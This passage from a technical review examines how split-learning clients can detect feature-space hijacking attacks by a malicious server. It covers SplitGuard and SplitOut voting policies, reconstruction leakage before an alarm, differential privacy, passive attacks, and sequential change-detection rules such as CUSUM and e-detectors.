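If errors are independent, the 98% false positive rate for single verdicts on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an error rate of only about 0.5% per verdict. By the same calculation, the 52% rate with 25% of the data corresponds to about 0.09% per verdict, and the 3% rate with half the data to about one error in 26,000 verdicts.

When nearly every run contains at least one error, the false positive rate per run is a poor measure of how common errors are. With 1% of the data, stopping on a single verdict gives a 98% false positive rate on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but requiring a majority of ten verdicts gives 2% on one and 14% on the other.

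Unusually poor reference collections could explain the two CIFAR-10 runs that the vote stopped, though independent errors can't. If one verdict in five were wrong throughout a run, the number of outliers in the window would rise from five to six about twice per epoch on average, and a false alarm would be likely. Two such runs among 100 would be enough to explain the result.

Errors could also come in short bursts in otherwise normal runs, for example while honest training is briefly unstable. The cause matters because a client can repair a poor reference collection before training starts but can only wait for a burst to end. A poor collection should produce outliers throughout the run, while a burst would produce them in only a few batches. Telling the two apart therefore requires a record of when the outliers occurred, but the published tables give only totals per run.

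EMNIST-digits, a larger set of handwritten digits, provides the clearest evidence for voting. Erdoğan and colleagues ran each setting 50 times. With 1% of the data, a single verdict stopped 98% of honest runs, while a majority vote over ten verdicts stopped none. The majority vote still stopped none with 0.1% of the data, which is 240 images or about four batches.

The stated EMNIST alarm times are too small to be fractions of an epoch's batches. For a window of one, the stated time is $4.1\times10^{-6}$, but the first of 3,750 batches is $2.7\times10^{-4}$ of the epoch. The stated time matches 1/240,000, where 240,000 is the number of images, so the researchers apparently divided the batch number by the number of images. If so, the single verdict raised its alarm at batch 1 and the majority at batch 10, as on the other datasets.

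EMNIST-digits' longer epoch doesn't explain why single verdicts fail there and succeed on MNIST. If errors are independent, a 98% false-alarm rate over 3,750 verdicts implies an error rate of about 0.1% per verdict. At that rate, MNIST's 938 verdicts would stop 62% of honest runs, but the researchers observed no false alarms there. Two sets of handwritten digits can need different windows, so a client can't safely assume that a setting will work on its own data.

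### Better verdicts instead of more verdicts

A client can also avoid false alarms without voting by improving the individual verdicts. On CIFAR-10 with 75% of the data, raising the alarm at the first outlier verdict stopped no honest runs and caught FSHA at batch 7.3 on average, before a majority vote over ten verdicts is possible.

Saving only three batches this way increases the client's local training from about seven batches to about 587, which is most of an epoch of the work it was meant to hand to the server. The extra work might suit a hospital with its own computers and very sensitive images, but it is unlikely to suit a phone.

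More reference data also made single verdicts slower to flag the attack. On average, the alarm came at batch 1.5 with 1% of the data and at batch 7.3 with 75%. A larger collection covers more of the variation in honest gradients, so the first hijacked ones probably stand out less. Some of the early alarms with small collections were luck, because a detector that often flags honest gradients will also flag some early hijacked ones by chance.

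The alarm times also show that outliers cluster during an attack. With 75% of the data, the first alarm came at batch 7.3 on average. If every hijacked gradient had the same independent chance of being an outlier, that chance would be about 14%, and six outliers in ten gradients would be very rare. Yet the majority vote caught every attack, at batch 12.6 on average. The sixth outlier can't come sooner than five batches after the first, so the measured gap of 5.3 batches is almost the minimum.

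The results with half the data follow the same pattern, with a first alarm at batch 6.1 and a majority at 11.3. On CIFAR-10, FSHA seems to look normal for a few batches and then produce outliers almost continuously. The spread of the alarm times supports this. With 75% of the data, the reported standard error implies that single-verdict alarms varied by only about 2.3 batches from run to run, whereas a constant 14% chance of an alarm at each batch would make them vary by nearly seven.

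For an attack like this, a majority-of-ten vote delays detection by about five batches after the first outlier, or until batch 10 if that is later. Honest errors are much more scattered when the reference data is adequate, so the vote removes most of them. The vote would not have the same advantage against an attack that produced outliers only occasionally.

This pattern also exposes an error in the CIFAR-10 results. With all the data, the reported alarm time against FSHA is 1.86% of an epoch, or batch 14.5, for both windows, with the same standard error. A majority can't normally form at the same batch as the first outlier. Against SplitSpy, the single-verdict time at this setting was 1.15% of an epoch, or batch 9.0, and times for the two attacks are close at the other settings. Adding five batches gives 14.0, close to the reported majority time, so the majority figure is probably correct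 and the single-verdict figure is probably a copy of it.

### When voting cannot help

Erdoğan and colleagues also replaced the local outlier factor with a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the honest gradients and flags anything outside it. They searched over several settings on CIFAR-10 and report the most successful. The SVM caught every attack, but most of its false positive rates were terrible:

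| Data used for reference | One verdict, false positive rate | Majority of ten, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% | 2% |
| 100% | 98% | 0% |

With half the data or less, the SVM stopped every run, whether or not there was an attack, so its perfect true positive rate is no better than that of a rule that always reports an attack. Voting didn't help because the individual verdicts were wrong too often. If errors were independent, even a 30% error rate per verdict would make the number of outliers rise from five to six about 12 times per CIFAR-10 epoch on average, making a false alarm almost certain.

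With the SVM, the vote became useful only when the client used 75% of its data. A single verdict still stopped every honest run, but a majority of ten stopped only 2%. If errors were independent, that 2% rate would correspond to about 8% wrong verdicts. The improvement from 50% to 75% of the data was therefore large, although the single-verdict column doesn't show it. The local outlier factor reached the same 2% rate with the same vote and only 1% of the data.

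## What the server learns before the alarm

To choose between a fast policy and a slow one, a client needs to know how much private data the server can recover at each point in training. The harm an attack does before the client stops it depends on this as well as on the number of batches before detection. An alarm at batch 550 protects very little if the server could already read the client's images at batch 300, but nearly everything if the server needed 3,000 batches to do so.

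### Measuring a reconstruction

Most researchers compare the original image with the server's reconstruction using two numbers. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2.$$

The mean squared error (MSE) is zero for a perfect copy. Its size depends on the pixel scale, so MSEs from different papers may not be comparable. Pasquini and colleagues scaled pixels to between −1 and 1, so their largest possible MSE is 4.

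MSE can be a poor measure of whether a person would recognize the picture. If a reconstruction is perfect except that every pixel is 0.4 too bright, its MSE is 0.16, but a person could still identify the picture.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) is closer to human judgment. It compares small patches of the two images. For patches $x$ and $y$ with mean brightness $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

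$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern. The score for a whole image is the average over its patches. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. In the example of the overbright picture, the second factor is exactly 1.

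### From noise to legible images

Under FSHA, the reconstruction error starts high and falls as the client's features come to resemble those of the server's encoder. Pasquini and colleagues tracked the MSE during training for client networks of four depths. Depth barely affected the final error, but it changed how quickly the attack reached it. A client may therefore gain time by keeping more layers, but the server still reconstructs the client's images if training continues.

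The server took about 1,000 iterations to learn simple images such as MNIST digits. If the first SplitGuard score arrives around batch 30, *Fast* can stop the attack about 3% of the way through those iterations, while *Avg-10* raises the alarm at 13%, *Avg-20* at 23% and *Voting* at 52%. SplitOut reaches its majority of ten at 1%, and Gradients Scrutinizer raises its alarm at step 59, or 6%.

These are shares of time, and leakage doesn't grow evenly with time. Fu and colleagues measured the images themselves. They compared what FSHA had recovered when Gradients Scrutinizer stopped it with what it recovered when nobody interfered:

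| Dataset | SSIM at the alarm | SSIM without detection | MSE at the alarm | MSE without detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.020 | 0.752 | 0.762 | 0.133 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.086 | 0.701 | 0.533 | 0.172 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.064 | 0.663 | 0.616 | 0.223 |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.062 | 0.451 | 0.552 | 0.289 |

At step 59 the server had recovered almost no structure on any of the four datasets. The reconstructions at the alarm had an MSE of 0.533. If Fu and colleagues kept the original attack's pixel scale, a blank image in CIFAR-10's average color would have an MSE of about 0.25, so the server would have come closer by guessing that color for every image.

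However, Fu and colleagues followed the original attack's settings and trained the client's layers with a learning rate of 0.00001. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the network. The SplitOut experiments used 0.001, 100 times larger. A server may need fewer batches to hijack a client that makes larger updates, so step 59 may be too late for some clients.

Erdoğan and colleagues ran FSHA up to the average alarm time of each SplitGuard policy and printed the server's reconstructions, but did not score them. The images were little better than random noise under *Fast* and became clearer with each slower policy. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images still lacked the distinguishing features of the originals at *Voting*'s alarm, while the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images were more accurate after a similar number of batches.

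Fu and colleagues report only one SSIM for SplitGuard, 0.086 when it stopped FSHA on CIFAR-10, the same as with Gradients Scrutinizer. They don't name the decision policy, but the match suggests an early alarm, and the figure can't be used to estimate what *Voting* would leave exposed at batch 550.

SplitOut stops attacks earlier still, and Erdoğan and colleagues report low SSIM values at its alarms. Without detection, FSHA reached an average SSIM of 0.85 on MNIST, 0.68 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on CIFAR-100, so the server had much less to gain on CIFAR-100. Fu and colleagues measured a higher value on CIFAR-10, 0.70, also without detection. An SSIM at the alarm is therefore best compared with the undetected SSIM from the same experiment.

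### When waiting is cheap

The measurements suggest that the amount the server learns stays near zero for a while and then climbs. A slower policy therefore reveals almost nothing more if it raises the alarm before the climb, but after that point each extra batch lets the server learn more.

On MNIST, *Voting* prevented no more false alarms than *Avg-10*, and its longer wait gave the server clearer digits. On CIFAR-10, *Voting* prevented most of the false alarms that *Fast* raised, and the server's images were still hard to recognize when the alarm came. Erdoğan and colleagues therefore consider a longer wait tolerable on complex tasks. The tasks that produce the most false alarms are also the ones on which FSHA is slowest.

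That pattern comes from a few image datasets, so a client shouldn't rely on it. The SSIM figures cover only the alarm and the end of an undetected attack, so they don't show when SSIM starts to rise. A client could find out by running FSHA against itself on similar public data, with its own network and learning rate, and recording the SSIM every few batches.

When the climb starts also depends on what the client wants to hide. A single attribute, such as a person's sex, leaks sooner than a full picture. The server can infer several attributes at once if it has suitable labeled examples. SSIM doesn't measure this kind of leak, because an output that is useless as a picture can still let the server guess a diagnosis correctly. A hospital would have to base its deadline on the sensitive attribute that leaks first.

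### The expected loss

A client can put leakage and false alarms into one formula. Let $q$ be the probability that the server attacks, $L$ the average harm from the data it has recovered by the time of the alarm, $r$ the policy's false positive rate, and $C$ the cost of stopping an honest run. Then

$$\text{expected loss}=q\,L+(1-q)\,r\,C.$$

This assumes the policy catches every attack, as SplitGuard's policies did in the published experiments. If a policy can miss attacks, $L$ must also include the harm from runs in which the server finishes undetected.

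This example uses the CIFAR-10 results for *Fast* (a 20% false positive rate, average alarm before batch 100) and *Voting* (2%, batch 550). The other numbers are invented. Full exposure of the data counts as a loss of 100 units, stopping an honest run counts as a loss of 10, and the chance of an attack is 5%. On one task, leakage is zero until batch 500 and then rises steadily to 100 at batch 3,000. On the other, it starts at batch 200 and reaches 100 at batch 1,000.

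| Leakage begins | Policy | Leakage at the alarm | Loss from attacks | Loss from false alarms | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 500 | *Fast* | 0 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Batch 500 | *Voting* | 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Batch 200 | *Fast* | 0 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Batch 200 | *Voting* | 43.75 | 2.19 | 0.19 | 2.38 |

*Voting* is much better on the first task and worse on the second, although its detection delay and false positive rate are the same. In general, *Voting* is the better choice as long as the extra leakage it allows is less than

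$$\frac{1-q}{q}\,(0.20-0.02)\,C,$$

which is about 34 units here. If the chance of an attack were 20%, the limit would be about 7.

The result depends heavily on $q$, which is hard to estimate. When $q$ is 1%, *Fast* has an expected loss of 1.98, compared with 1 for a client with no detector. *Voting* does better than both, with an expected loss of 0.64 on the task that leaks early. A low estimate of $q$ can also make attacks more likely, because a server has more reason to attack clients that it expects not to be checking.

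The formula requires the average leakage over many runs, which can be higher than the leakage at the average alarm time. Because SplitGuard picks its fake batches at random, the time at which the fiftieth score arrives has a standard deviation of about 67 batches. If *Voting*'s average alarm comes at batch 550, about one attack in six continues past batch 617. If leakage starts to climb around batch 600, those late runs account for most of the harm.

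### Buying time with differential privacy

A client might also use differential privacy to slow the attack down, giving a cautious policy time to detect it. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the result of a computation only slightly. In training, the usual method is to limit the size of each gradient and add random noise before updating the network. A smaller value of the privacy parameter $\epsilon$ means more noise and stronger privacy.

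In *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, Gawron and Stubbings (2022) had the client apply this method to the gradients it received from an FSHA server. On MNIST without noise, the server recovered the digits within 10,000 iterations. With $\epsilon=10$, its images were far worse at that point, but the error was still falling, and after 100,000 iterations (about 100 epochs) the images were very accurate. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the error was much higher after 100,000 iterations but still falling.

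Differential privacy noise keeps a finished model from memorizing individual records while still allowing it to learn. This doesn't prevent FSHA, which needs only a client network that can learn. The server reads the private data from the outputs the client sends during training. Gawron and Stubbings conclude that differential privacy "can at most delay FSHA convergence".

Erdoğan and colleagues point out in their SplitGuard paper that a delay still helps a client that is running a detector. If noise postpones the first legible image from batch 500 to batch 2,000, there is plenty of time for *Voting* to detect the attack first.

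But noise also slows honest learning, and SplitGuard's honest scores stay low until the model has learned something. The client can keep noise out of the scores by computing them from the original gradients and using the noisy ones only for its updates. Learning would still be slower, so the client may have to extend the warm-up and lose some of the time it gained. A test of this combination would need to measure how long the noise delays the attack and how long it delays reliable scores.

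Noise also lowers accuracy. Fu and colleagues found that honest training on MNIST reached 99.8% accuracy without noise, 98.5% with $\epsilon=10$ and 91.5% with $\epsilon=0.5$. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 83.4%, 74.9% and 66.0%. FSHA could still reconstruct private images from both datasets after 100,000 steps. Using noise with $\epsilon=10$ to slow down a possible attack would lower a client's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than eight percentage points, even if the server were honest.

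### Servers that train honestly and still reconstruct data

The server can also learn about the private data without hijacking training, a case the discussion so far has left out. In a passive attack, it trains the agreed task correctly and tries to reconstruct the data from the outputs it receives. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025), a review of attacks on split learning, notes that passive attacks give the attacker less control but are harder to detect. A hijacking detector cannot detect them at all, because the gradients are those of honest training. The scores are therefore good, and no threshold or voting rule can reveal the attack.

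Passive attacks used to produce much worse images than FSHA, especially when the client kept many layers. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) nearly closed that gap. On CIFAR-10, with seven levels of the network on the client's side, the attack reconstructed images with an MSE below 0.025. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the pixel scale may differ from the one used for FSHA. Keeping the labels private didn't help much, because the server inferred over 98% of them correctly. The attack needs auxiliary data similar to the client's, but it remained effective when that data was limited or when the server didn't know the architecture of the client's layers.

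Stopping at an alarm denies the server any further outputs, but the server keeps those it already has. By batch 550, a CIFAR-10 client has sent outputs for about 35,000 of its 50,000 training images. This total includes SplitGuard's fake batches, since only their labels are false. FSHA's decoder may not be able to reconstruct images from the earliest outputs, which came from client layers that the server had not yet reshaped. The server can still store those outputs and try other methods later, so a low SSIM at the alarm does not limit what the server can eventually learn.

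A client needs a different defense against this, one that reduces the information in each output. Zhu and colleagues found that reconstruction gets harder when the client keeps more layers or uses narrower ones. In *LightSplit*, Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026) have the client compress its outputs with a fixed random projection, which can reduce 4,096 numbers per image to 128, so the discarded part never reaches the server. They report that this made the best current attacks up to seven times less effective while the model kept 97.3% of its original accuracy. The method has no formal privacy guarantee, and they tested it against servers that follow the protocol, so it would complement a hijacking detector rather than replace one.

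Clients that fine-tune language models may have no safe waiting period. FSHA is slow at first because the server has to reshape a client network it knows nothing about. In fine-tuning, the client's layers usually start as a copy of a pretrained model that the server also has. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that fine-tuning changes the parameters so little that the server can use its own copy to predict the client's labels accurately. As Liu and colleagues point out, those labels contain the raw text. The 2026 paper also describes attacks that search for the input words that best match the client's outputs, and a stronger one that also uses the gradients. A server that starts with a good copy of the client's layers could begin recovering text from the first batch, before any of the policies has a score to use.

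## What the theory of sequential detection says about the trade-off

Statisticians have studied decisions from noisy streams of evidence since the 1940s, and they have found the best possible rule for each of two idealized versions of the client's problem. In the first, called sequential hypothesis testing, the server is either honest throughout or hostile from the first batch, and the client wants to know which. In the second, called change detection, an honest server can turn hostile at any time.

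Both rules measure evidence in the same way. Suppose the client knows the probability density of honest scores, $f_0$, and of attacked scores, $f_1$. The evidence in a score $x$ is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\ell(x)=\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

which is positive if the score is more typical of an attack and negative if it is more typical of honest training. When scores are independent, the client can add up their evidence.

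Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which a score falls below the honest average. Suppose $z$ is normal with variance 1 and an attack raises its mean from 0 to $\delta$. Then $\ell=\delta(z-\delta/2)$. For $\delta=1$, a score one standard deviation below the honest average adds 0.5 to the total, and a score at the average subtracts 0.5.

### An attack from the first batch

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) during the Second World War. It works like this:

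1. Choose an acceptable probability of a false alarm, $\alpha$, and of a missed attack, $\beta$.
2. Set an upper limit of $\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ and a lower limit of $\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$.
3. Start a total at zero and add $\ell(x)$ for each new score.
4. Report an attack if the total reaches the upper limit, accept the server as honest if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise wait for another score.

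With both error rates at 1%, the limits are 4.6 and −4.6. An attack with $\delta=1$ adds 0.5 per score on average, so the test takes about nine scores, or slightly more because the last score usually overshoots the limit. A test with a fixed sample size would need 22 scores for the same error rates. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer scores on average, whether the server is honest or hostile. The proof requires independent scores and a known distribution for each case.

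The lower limit is dangerous for a client because a server could behave well until accepted and then attack. The client can drop that limit and keep only the upper one, set at $\log(1/\alpha)$. The probability that an honest server ever reaches the upper limit is then at most $\alpha$, however long training lasts, a guarantee that *Fast* and *Avg-k* lack.

But evidence of honesty still accumulates in the total. For $\delta=1$, the total would be around −50 after 100 honest scores. If an attack began then, the total would take about 110 more scores to reach 4.6.

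### An attack that can begin at any time

E. S. Page's cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), published in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

```
def cusum(S, evidence, b):
    W = 0
    for x in S:
        W = max(0, W + evidence(x))
        if W >= b:
            return True
    return False
```

In honest training the average evidence is negative, so $W$ stays near zero. During an attack the average is positive and $W$ climbs until it reaches the threshold $b$. Here is an invented run with $\delta=1$ and $b=5.07$, in which the attack begins at the fourth score:

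| Score number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0.2 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Evidence, $z-0.5$ | −0.3 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| $W$ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

The client stops at the eighth score. Without the reset, the total would be only 3.7 at that point.

To call a rule "best", one has to decide how to measure delay when nobody knows when the attack will start. Let $\nu$ be the number of the first attacked score and $T$ the number of the score that triggers the alarm. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the two usual criteria. Gary Lorden's, from 1971, is

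$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ E_\nu\big[(T-\nu+1)^+\mid x_1,\dots,x_{\nu-1}\big].$$

This is the average delay for the worst possible starting time and the worst possible sequence of honest scores before it. (The "ess sup" is a maximum that ignores events of probability zero, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero.) Moshe Pollak's criterion is less pessimistic:

$$\sup_{\nu}\ E_\nu\big[T-\nu\mid T\ge\nu\big].$$

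Pollak's measure of delay also takes the worst starting time, but averages over the earlier scores in runs that have had no false alarm. Unlike Pollak's, Lorden's measure counts the score that triggers the alarm, which adds one to the delay.

For CUSUM, the worst case under both criteria is an attack that starts with the first score, because $W$ is then at zero, as far from the threshold as it can be. Most hijacking experiments start the attack with the first batch, so they would test CUSUM in its worst case.

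### The log-run-length law

Lorden found how the smallest possible worst-case delay depends on the false-alarm requirement, and Tze Leung Lai later extended the result to Pollak's criterion. If a rule must have an average run length of at least $\gamma$, then for large $\gamma$ its worst-case delay is at least about

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{D(f_1\Vert f_0)},\qquad D(f_1\Vert f_0)=\int f_1(x)\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx.$$

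$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of attacked and honest scores, which is the average evidence in one attacked score. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For the normal example it equals $\delta^2/2$, so halving the shift quadruples the delay.

In CUSUM, a threshold of $b=\log\gamma$ guarantees an average run length of at least $\gamma$, and during an attack $W$ climbs by $D$ per score on average. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) derives the delay formula from Wald's identity, by which the average total equals the average number of scores multiplied by the average evidence in each. CUSUM therefore reaches the bound as $\gamma$ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved the stronger result that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every average run length.

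Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only $2.3/D$ scores to the delay, or 4.6 scores for $\delta=1$. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, computed CUSUM's delay directly. When the average run length rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the delay rises from 10.25 scores to 14.83, almost exactly as predicted. For a single-score trigger, the same change raises the delay from 55 scores to 305.

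### A comparison at equal false-alarm rates

Every rule in the table is set to an average run length of 1,000 scores. Delays include the score that triggers the alarm, and the batch figures assume $P_F=0.1$ and leave out the warm-up.

| Rule | Shift of 2 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, $\log(1000)/D$ | 3.5 scores, 35 batches | 13.8 scores, 138 batches |
| CUSUM designed for that shift | about 3.4 scores, 34 batches | 10.25 scores, 103 batches |
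| Single-score trigger | 7.3 scores, 73 batches | 55 scores, 550 batches |
| Mean of ten, attack from the first score | 10 scores, 100 batches | about 12 scores, 120 batches |
| Mean of ten, attack after a long honest stretch | about 5 scores, 50 batches | about 10 scores, 100 batches |

The single-score trigger fires when a score falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below the honest average, which an honest score does once in 1,000 times. If scores shift down by 2 standard deviations, 13.8% of them cross that limit, so the average delay before detection is 7.3 batches. If they shift down by 1, only 1.8% cross it, and the average delay is 55 batches.

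The limit for a moving average is harder to calculate because neighboring windows share most of their scores. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2019), in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of random variables*, treat the moving sum as a continuous random curve and then correct for its discrete steps. They find this very accurate even for short windows. This kind of calculation gives a limit of about 0.89 standard deviations below the honest average for a mean of ten scores. The client can set this limit without knowing how strong the attack is, an advantage that *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) points out. The delays in the last two rows are rough estimates.

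A mean of ten scores with a properly adjusted threshold is therefore nearly as good as CUSUM against the weaker attack. It does worse mainly at the start of training, while it waits for a full window. *Avg-10* may not do as well, because its threshold is fixed at 0.9.

The formula's lower bound of 13.8 scores holds only in the limit of very long run lengths, so CUSUM's shorter delay of 10.25 scores does not contradict it. At a run length of 1,000, a threshold of $\log 1000=6.9$ is higher than necessary, since 5.07 is enough.

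At an average run length of 1,000 scores, a client still stops roughly 9% of honest runs in one MNIST epoch. Reducing that to 1% requires an average run length of about 10,000 scores.

The same method works for SplitOut's yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose the verdicts are independent, and 0.5% of them are "outlier" in honest training and 90% during an attack. Each outlier verdict then adds $\log(0.9/0.005)=5.2$ to the total, and each inlier verdict subtracts 2.3. A false positive rate of about 1% per CIFAR-10 epoch requires a threshold of about 11.3, which three outliers in a row exceed. CUSUM could therefore stop this attack at batch 3, whereas a majority vote over ten batches could not stop it until batch 10. However, SplitOut's errors in honest training cluster, so its real false positive rate at this threshold would be higher.

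### Why the average run length can mislead

A rule that stops half of honest runs at the first score and the other half at score 1,999 has an average run length of 1,000, but it is useless. SplitGuard's slow starts cause a milder version of this problem.

Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, recommend limiting a different quantity, the probability of a false alarm in the next $m$ scores given that there has been none so far:

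$$\sup_{k\ge0}\ P_\infty(T\le k+m\mid T>k)\le\alpha.$$

Here $P_\infty$ is the probability when no attack ever happens. They prove that this condition implies an average run length of at least $1+m(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, but that no average run length, however long, implies the condition. For $m=92$ scores and $\alpha=1\%$, that means an average run length of at least 9,109. The two requirements are almost interchangeable in the ideal case of independent scores from one distribution, where CUSUM's false alarms arrive at a nearly constant rate, but not for a client whose first epoch is the risky one.

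### Which assumptions SplitGuard's scores break

The delays above are predictions for idealized scores, and there seem to be no measured ones. A search of arXiv for tests of CUSUM or the SPRT on hijacking scores returned only the SplitGuard and SplitOut papers, both by Erdoğan and colleagues, and neither contains such a test. One may have been published elsewhere. Three of the assumptions behind these rules are likely to cause trouble when the rules are applied to SplitGuard.

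**Known distributions.** A client could estimate $f_0$ by training honestly on public data, but $f_1$ depends on an unknown attacker. If the client designs CUSUM for a shift of $\delta$ and the real shift is $\delta'$, the average evidence per score is $\delta(\delta'-\delta/2)$. A rule designed for a shift of 2 therefore gains no evidence on average from an attack with a shift of 1, and detects it only through chance fluctuations. Designing for the weakest attack worth catching is safer. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes two other remedies: using whichever attack strength best fits the scores so far, or averaging the likelihood ratio over many possible strengths. Both usually take more computation, which hardly matters for 92 scores.

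**Independence.** A client that ignores the overlap between SplitGuard scores counts the same evidence repeatedly and raises more false alarms than planned. Xie and colleagues explain that the theory extends to dependent scores if the client replaces $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ with the likelihood ratio of the new score given all the earlier ones. $D$ then becomes the long-run average evidence per score. If normal scores $j$ places apart have a correlation of $0.9^j$, that average is 19 times smaller than for independent scores. For a shift of 1, the formula then gives about 262 scores (nearly three MNIST epochs) instead of 14.

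The client would do better to remove the influence of earlier measurements from each score before looking for an attack. If $A_n$ is a running average of $n$ measurements, the latest measurement is $nA_n-(n-1)A_{n-1}$, so the client can recover the independent values exactly. SplitGuard's formula isn't a plain average, but a client that stores individual gradients could compute each score from only the newest ones. Each score would be noisier, but CUSUM could accumulate the evidence across scores.

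**A stable honest baseline.** This may be the most serious of the three, because a rule that accumulates evidence is as sensitive to small errors in the assumed baseline as to small attacks. Suppose honest scores average half a standard deviation lower than the client assumed, perhaps because the model is learning slowly. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 then has no downward drift to hold it near zero, and its average run length falls from 1,000 scores to about 39. Most honest servers would trigger it within an MNIST epoch.

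### Rules that assume less

The simplest nonparametric CUSUM, meaning one that needs no formula for the distributions, replaces the log-likelihood ratio with the distance below a reference value $c$:

$$W_n=\max(0,\ W_{n-1}+c-x_n).$$

The rule needs only that honest scores average above $c$ and attacked scores average below $c$. With $c=0.9$, a score of 0.98 subtracts 0.08 and a score of 0.60 adds 0.30, so an alarm threshold of 1 stops the attack after four scores of 0.60. The client has to find a suitable threshold by simulating honest runs. The rule does not solve the problem of slow starts, because an honest run that opened with scores of 0.30 and 0.45 would trigger the alarm after those two scores.

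Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, use examples instead of a reference value. Their algorithm takes new observations in pairs and compares each pair with two random draws from a collection of normal data. It subtracts a small constant from the estimated difference and adds the result to $W$. It can detect a change to any distribution far enough from the normal one, and the constant sets how far that is. In their demonstration, the variance of the data quadrupled at observation 200. Ordinary CUSUM, which was given both distributions, raised its alarm at observation 212, and the kernel version at 225. The method suits cases with plenty of background data, whereas SplitOut's smallest reference collections contain fewer than ten gradients.

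E-detectors have a false-alarm guarantee that doesn't depend on simulations. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) developed them in *E-detectors* for cases where the client can describe honest data only loosely. Their running example is a change in the mean of bounded values that need not be independent or identically distributed. SplitGuard's situation is similar because its scores lie between 0 and 1.

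A simple version works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. Suppose that in honest training the expected value of the next score, given all the earlier ones, is always at least 0.9. For each score the client computes a payoff

$$L_n=1+5\,(0.9-x_n).$$

The payoff is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the server is honest, so the client can't expect to profit. The client then starts a new bet of one unit at every score and lets all the old ones ride:

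$$M_n=(M_{n-1}+1)\,L_n,\qquad M_0=0.$$

It reports an attack when $M_n\ge\gamma$, which guarantees an average run length of at least $\gamma$. By score $n$ the client has staked $n$ units on bets that are fair at best, so its expected winnings at the alarm can't exceed the expected number of scores up to then. The winnings at the alarm are at least $\gamma$, so the expected number of scores is too.

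If attacked scores are all 0.60, each payoff is 2.5 and $M$ rises through 2.5, 8.8, 24, 63, 161, 405 and 1,016. With the guaranteed average run length set to 1,000, the client stops after seven scores. If honest scores are all 0.98, $M$ never exceeds 1.5.

A client that wants to limit its false positive rate for the whole run can place one bet at the start and multiply the payoffs. If the server is honest, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the client checks. This method is the nonparametric counterpart of the SPRT with its lower limit removed, and it has the same weakness against late attacks. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes the choice between these two kinds of guarantee and notes that limiting the probability of any false alarm often lengthens the detection delay.

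E-detectors don't require independent scores, but the client must still correctly specify what honest scores look like. When training starts slowly on CIFAR-10, the expected next SplitGuard score can be below 0.9 even with an honest server. The bets then become profitable, and the guarantee no longer applies.

When the normal level is unknown, a client can compare recent scores with earlier ones. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) reviews a method by Shekhar and Ramdas that does this with a "backward confidence sequence", a series of intervals for the mean computed backward from the latest observation. If these intervals no longer overlap those computed forward from the start, the mean has changed. The method can't detect a server that attacks from the first batch, because there is no honest period to compare with.

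### Detection with a deadline

If reconstructions stay illegible up to some batch and then quickly become clear, the client wants to maximize the probability of an alarm before that point. An alarm one batch too late counts as a miss, so average delay is the wrong measure.

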